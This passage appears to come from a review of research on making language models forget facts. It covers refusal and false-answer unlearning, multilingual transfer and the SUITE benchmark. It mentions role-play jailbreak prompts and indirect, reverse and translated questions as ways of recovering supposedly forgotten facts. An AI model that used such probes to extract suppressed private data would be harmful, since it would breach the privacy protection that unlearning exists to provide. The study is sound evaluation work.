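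ReLearn also remained effective when Xu and colleagues altered the prompts. A role-play prompt designed to get around restrictions lowered the forgetting rate by 5.0% for gradient ascent and 9.1% for NPO, but raised it by 6.9% for ReLearn. When this prompt was used to ask how fans could contact an invented writer, the ReLearn model mentioned her official email channel without giving the address. It completed "Sven Eriksson resides at" with a vague description of a prominent European city. The true answer was a street address in Stockholm, so vague answers can still reveal part of a fact.

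These scores measure only what the model writes. Forget quality, which Mekala and colleagues compute from probabilities, barely improved when they trained on false answers without also training against the true ones. ReLearn's varied questions may make up for not training against the true answers, or its measure may be easier to do well on.

An ablation that removed the question variants and kept the vague answers could help decide this, but Xu and colleagues don't report one. They varied only the amount of general data, and overlap with the forgotten answers stayed at 0.27 or 0.28. ReLearn differs from gradient ascent and NPO in its target, its loss and its range of questions, so the results support the method as a whole but don't show what the varied questions contribute.

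### The same questions in five languages

Translating a question changes every word but keeps the meaning. Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, translated TOFU into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. They taught Qwen2.5 7B about all the invented authors in one language, then trained it to forget two of them in either the same language or another one. The main experiments varied only the language. They all used the DPO loss, with an "I don't know" reply preferred to the true answer.

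The next table covers questions in the language in which the model learned the facts. Scores run from 0 to 100, based on whether a separate model judges that the reply matches the true answer. The last five columns show the change after unlearning in each language, averaged over five choices of authors.

| Language of the facts | Score before | English | Chinese | German | Russian | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
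| English | 93 | −90 | −7 | −17 | −13 | −16 |
| Chinese | 82 | 0 | −77 | +2 | +2 | +6 |
| German | 90 | −41 | −3 | −86 | −10 | −8 |
| Russian | 95 | −10 | −6 | −11 | −90 | −3 |
| Turkish | 99 | −55 | −17 | −29 | −16 | −95 |

Unlearning in the language in which the model learned the facts lowers the score by an average of 88 points, compared with about 13 points for unlearning in another language. Training a model to say "I don't know" in a different language therefore often leaves most of the facts available in the original one.

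Xiang and colleagues find that transfer is better between languages that share a script or a language family, and that English, which is common in training data, transfers more strongly than most. Unlearning in English lowered the score of the model that had learned the facts in Turkish by 55 points, even though that model scored only 11 when asked in English. It had no effect on the model that had learned them in Chinese.

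These results are compatible with those of Liu and colleagues, whose English refusals carried over to Spanish and French. Their model knew the facts mainly from English text and had unlearned them in English. In the same situation, Xiang and colleagues also found that scores fell in the other four languages, from between 10 and 15 to between 4 and 10, though the low starting scores left little room for a larger drop. They found that most of the facts survived when the model unlearned them in a different language from the one it had learned them in, a case Liu and colleagues didn't test.

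The weak transfer doesn't seem to be specific to refusals, because gradient ascent and NPO gave similar patterns. Xiang and colleagues also compared the model's activations before and after unlearning. The activations changed little in the early and middle layers and more in the later ones. They interpret this as a sign that the training suppresses the answer without removing the knowledge, but caution that similar activations don't prove the model is retrieving the same facts.

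The main experiments don't compare a varied pool of refusals with a single refusal. A larger pool would still pair the refusals with the same questions, so the refusals might not transfer any better. The main results also come from unlearning in one language at a time. A direct test of whether more varied questions help would train refusals in, say, English and German together and then ask questions in Turkish.

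### When every question has the same structure

Even within one language, a forget set can contain so many similar sentences that training acts mostly on the words they share. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) studied TOFU questions that ask for an author's full name. A typical answer is that the full name of the author born in Kuwait City is Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. Only the name needs to be forgotten, but the rest of the wording recurs in answers about other authors. If ten answers begin with "The full name of", one pass of gradient ascent lowers the probability of that opening ten times and of each name once.

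Yoon and colleagues measured this imbalance by dividing the model's average loss on the shared words by its average loss on the names:

$$\text{loss ratio} = \frac{L_{\text{template}}}{L_{\text{keyword}}}$$

A ratio near 1 means that the model gives both about equally low probability. The ratio rose steadily during unlearning, so training suppressed the standard phrasing more than the names. Further training on name questions about other authors restored the forgotten names much more than training on other facts about the forgotten authors did, because the name questions brought back the suppressed phrasing.

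To even out the forgetting, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the questions in different structures. They measured similarity by the number of character changes needed to turn one sentence into another, on a scale where 1 means identical. The average similarity between the forget questions and name questions about other authors fell from 0.45 to 0.22.

After this change, the loss ratio settled near 1 and the names disappeared in fewer training steps. The model also lost less of its other knowledge. The average of three scores on retained TOFU authors rose from 0.16 with the original questions to 0.31 with the varied ones. On real authors it rose from 0.40 to 0.49, and on facts about the world it barely changed.

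Both runs used gradient ascent without a replacement answer, so comparing them isolates the effect of question range fairly well. Varied questions can therefore improve forgetting without changing the answer the model learns to give. However, Yoon and colleagues scored forgetting on questions that ask for the full name, so the result doesn't show whether the model would also fail to pick the name from a list.

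It is also unclear how far the explanation applies to refusals trained with cross-entropy, which doesn't directly train the model against the shared words in the true answers. Varying the questions could still help by making their structure a weaker cue for refusing, but only if the retain set includes questions with the same structures, paired with correct answers.

### Direct questions compared with a wider set

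Peleg and colleagues built a training set called SUITE that varies both the questions to forget and the questions to keep. It covers four topics, including the 1986 Challenger disaster, with 25 facts each. The test questions take three forms:

- A direct question names the topic, as in asking how many seconds after liftoff the Challenger broke apart.
- A reverse question gives the fact and asks for the topic, as in asking which shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff.
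- An indirect question leaves out the name, as in asking how long into the flight the disaster of January 1986 occurred.

Each question has ten paraphrases and five fill-in-the-blank versions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the versions for training and Gemini 3 Pro wrote those for testing, so a model can't pass by recognizing one writer's style. A fact counts as forgotten only if the model doesn't reveal it on any of its test questions. SUITE's training data includes direct and reverse questions, while indirect questions appear only in the test.

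For comparison, Peleg and colleagues trained the same methods on a narrower set containing only direct questions about the disaster. Two of the methods train the model to refuse. JensUn, an earlier method, uses a short fixed refusal, and their own JensUn++ uses "Unfortunately, I am unable to verify this information." Both measure the distance from the target with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a bounded measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The other methods supply no replacement answer. One of them, PDU, treats unlearning as a constrained optimization problem.

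The table gives the published percentages for Llama 3.2 3B as numbers of facts out of 25. "Indirect only" is the number of facts that a model did not reveal on any direct question but did reveal on an indirect one.

| Method | Indirect only, narrow training | Indirect only, SUITE | Reverse, narrow training | Reverse, SUITE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JensUn++ (refusal) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| JensUn (refusal) | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
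| Gradient difference | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| NPO | 3 | 1 | 23 | 0 |
| PDU | 3 | 2 | 23 | 6 |
| RMU | 19 | 15 | 25 | 24 |

After narrow training, the NPO model still revealed 23 of the 25 facts when asked in reverse, but after training on the wider set, SUITE, it revealed none. The narrow result makes sense because the answer to the reverse question is "Challenger", a word that training against "73" doesn't affect. SUITE includes reverse questions, though, so the improvement shows only that training on a question form helps with new wordings of that form.

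Indirect questions are a better test of breadth because neither training set contains them. The gains on these questions are smaller, at one to three facts for gradient difference, NPO and PDU. RMU gained four, but the model still revealed 15 facts that it did not reveal when asked directly. Training on a wider range of questions therefore seems to help a great deal with the question forms it includes but only a little with others.

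Models trained with the two refusal methods revealed no additional facts on indirect questions, and very few on reverse ones, even after narrow training. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that refusals fail on question forms not used in training unless the training questions are varied. But after narrow training, both refusal models also failed every question about the shuttle Challenger that was unrelated to the disaster, whereas the original model had answered 44% of these correctly. They may have learned to refuse most questions connected with the shuttle, which would make them refuse many forms of question without removing any particular fact.

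SUITE counters this by adding retain questions that break the link between a surface cue and a refusal. Some copy the form of a forget question, such as one about how many seconds Usain Bolt took to run 100 metres. Others reuse its words, such as one about the depth of the Challenger Deep in the ocean. Training also pairs each retain question with a forget question in the same format, so neither the format nor the word "Challenger" reliably predicts a refusal.

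These additions seem to work. The original model averaged 51.1% accuracy on retained questions. With SUITE instead of narrow training, average accuracy rose from 47.1% to 50.5% for JensUn++ and from 23.8% to 45.2% for gradient difference. NPO was the exception, with a slight drop from 40.8% to 39.8%.

Peleg and colleagues kept each method's loss and target the same but changed the forget and retain questions together, which also makes it harder to say what caused the better forgetting. They chose each method's settings for SUITE on the Challenger topic, and this may favour SUITE in the comparison.

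The learning rate mattered at least as much as the questions. When JensUn++ trained on SUITE with a learning rate of one millionth, the model still revealed 96% of the facts in at least one form. At two millionths, it revealed 4%. Both runs used the same target, loss and questions, so a comparison at a single learning rate could easily lead researchers to credit the wrong cause.

The results held up when Peleg and colleagues unlearned all four topics in sequence. JensUn++ reduced the average share of facts that Llama revealed from 95% to 3%, and Llama produced no gibberish. JensUn reduced the share to 14%, but 77% of the model's replies to forgotten questions were gibberish. Adding role-play prompts and questions in French and Spanish raised the share of facts revealed by at most two percentage points for any of the five methods, although none of those forms appeared in training.

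Two features of JensUn++ may help its refusals spread. On average, the refusal follows part of the true answer in half of the training examples, so the model learns to refuse even after it has begun to reveal the fact. The loss also gives half its weight to the first word. Adding "Unfortunately," to the model's usual refusal also left less of the forgotten knowledge accessible.

### Two targets and two ranges of questions

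A better experiment would test two replacement answers, each with a narrow and a wide range of questions. Suppose researchers want a model to forget the birth years of 100 people. In two of the four runs, the model learns to reply "I don't know". In the other two, it learns false years, such as 1952 for Stephen King. One run in each pair uses twelve wordings of the direct question for each person. The other uses four direct questions, four incomplete sentences and four follow-up turns for each person, so every run has the same number of examples.

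The prompt for an incomplete sentence would have to ask the model to fill in the blank, so that it could refuse. The false years would also have to be the same in every form. Otherwise, the runs with varied questions would contain more falsehoods as well as more forms.

All four runs would use the same retain set, with all three forms in it. In the runs with only direct questions to forget, the model would then see incomplete sentences only with correct answers and might learn to keep answering them. The main test should therefore use forms that appear in neither the forget set nor the retain set, such as multiple choice, spelled-out answers and questions in French. Researchers would score both the replies and the probability of 1947 relative to wrong years, and adjust the multiple-choice results for guessing.

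They would also need to try several learning rates in each run and compare models that had lost similar amounts of the knowledge they were meant to keep. Cross-entropy is a sensible loss to start with because it doesn't include a push against the true answer, which could hide the effect of the target. It may cause little forgetting with false answers, so it would be useful to repeat the experiment with DPO.

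The invented figures below show how much forgetting, from 0 to 100, each explanation predicts on the new forms.

| Explanation | Refusals, direct only | Refusals, several forms | False answers, direct only | False answers, several forms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the range matters | 20 | 60 | 20 | 60 |
| Only the target matters | 20 | 20 | 60 | 60 |
| Refusals need varied questions and false answers don't | 20 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
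| False answers work only with varied questions | 20 | 20 | 20 | 60 |

The third pattern would fit the trigger-response hypothesis best. The fourth would suggest that a model can memorize "1952" as the reply to one kind of question as easily as it memorizes a refusal. To tell whether the target changes the benefit of varied questions, researchers can compare the two gains:

$$(F_{\text{refusal, several}} - F_{\text{refusal, direct}}) - (F_{\text{false, several}} - F_{\text{false, direct}})$$

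Here $F$ is the amount of forgetting. The result is 0 in the first two patterns, 40 in the third and −40 in the fourth.

Existing studies cover parts of this design:

| Target | Direct questions only | Several forms |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | JensUn and JensUn++ with narrow training; Xiang and colleagues, in one language at a time | JensUn and JensUn++ with SUITE |
| False answers | AltPO | ReLearn comes closest, with vague answers |

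Peleg and colleagues come closest to filling a whole row of the table, since they trained the same refusals on both the narrow and the wide range of questions. Indirect questions were the only basic form that was new to both ranges, and the refusal models already revealed no additional facts on them after narrow training, so a wider range could not improve that result. Yoon and colleagues varied the questions without using any replacement answer, so their experiment is not in the table.

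None of these four studies trains models to give specific false answers on both ranges. SUITE would be convenient for this because it already has the varied questions and the matching retain set. Researchers could replace JensUn++'s refusal with invented facts and leave the loss unchanged. Training on one SUITE topic takes about an hour and a half, so even a sweep over several learning rates would be practical.
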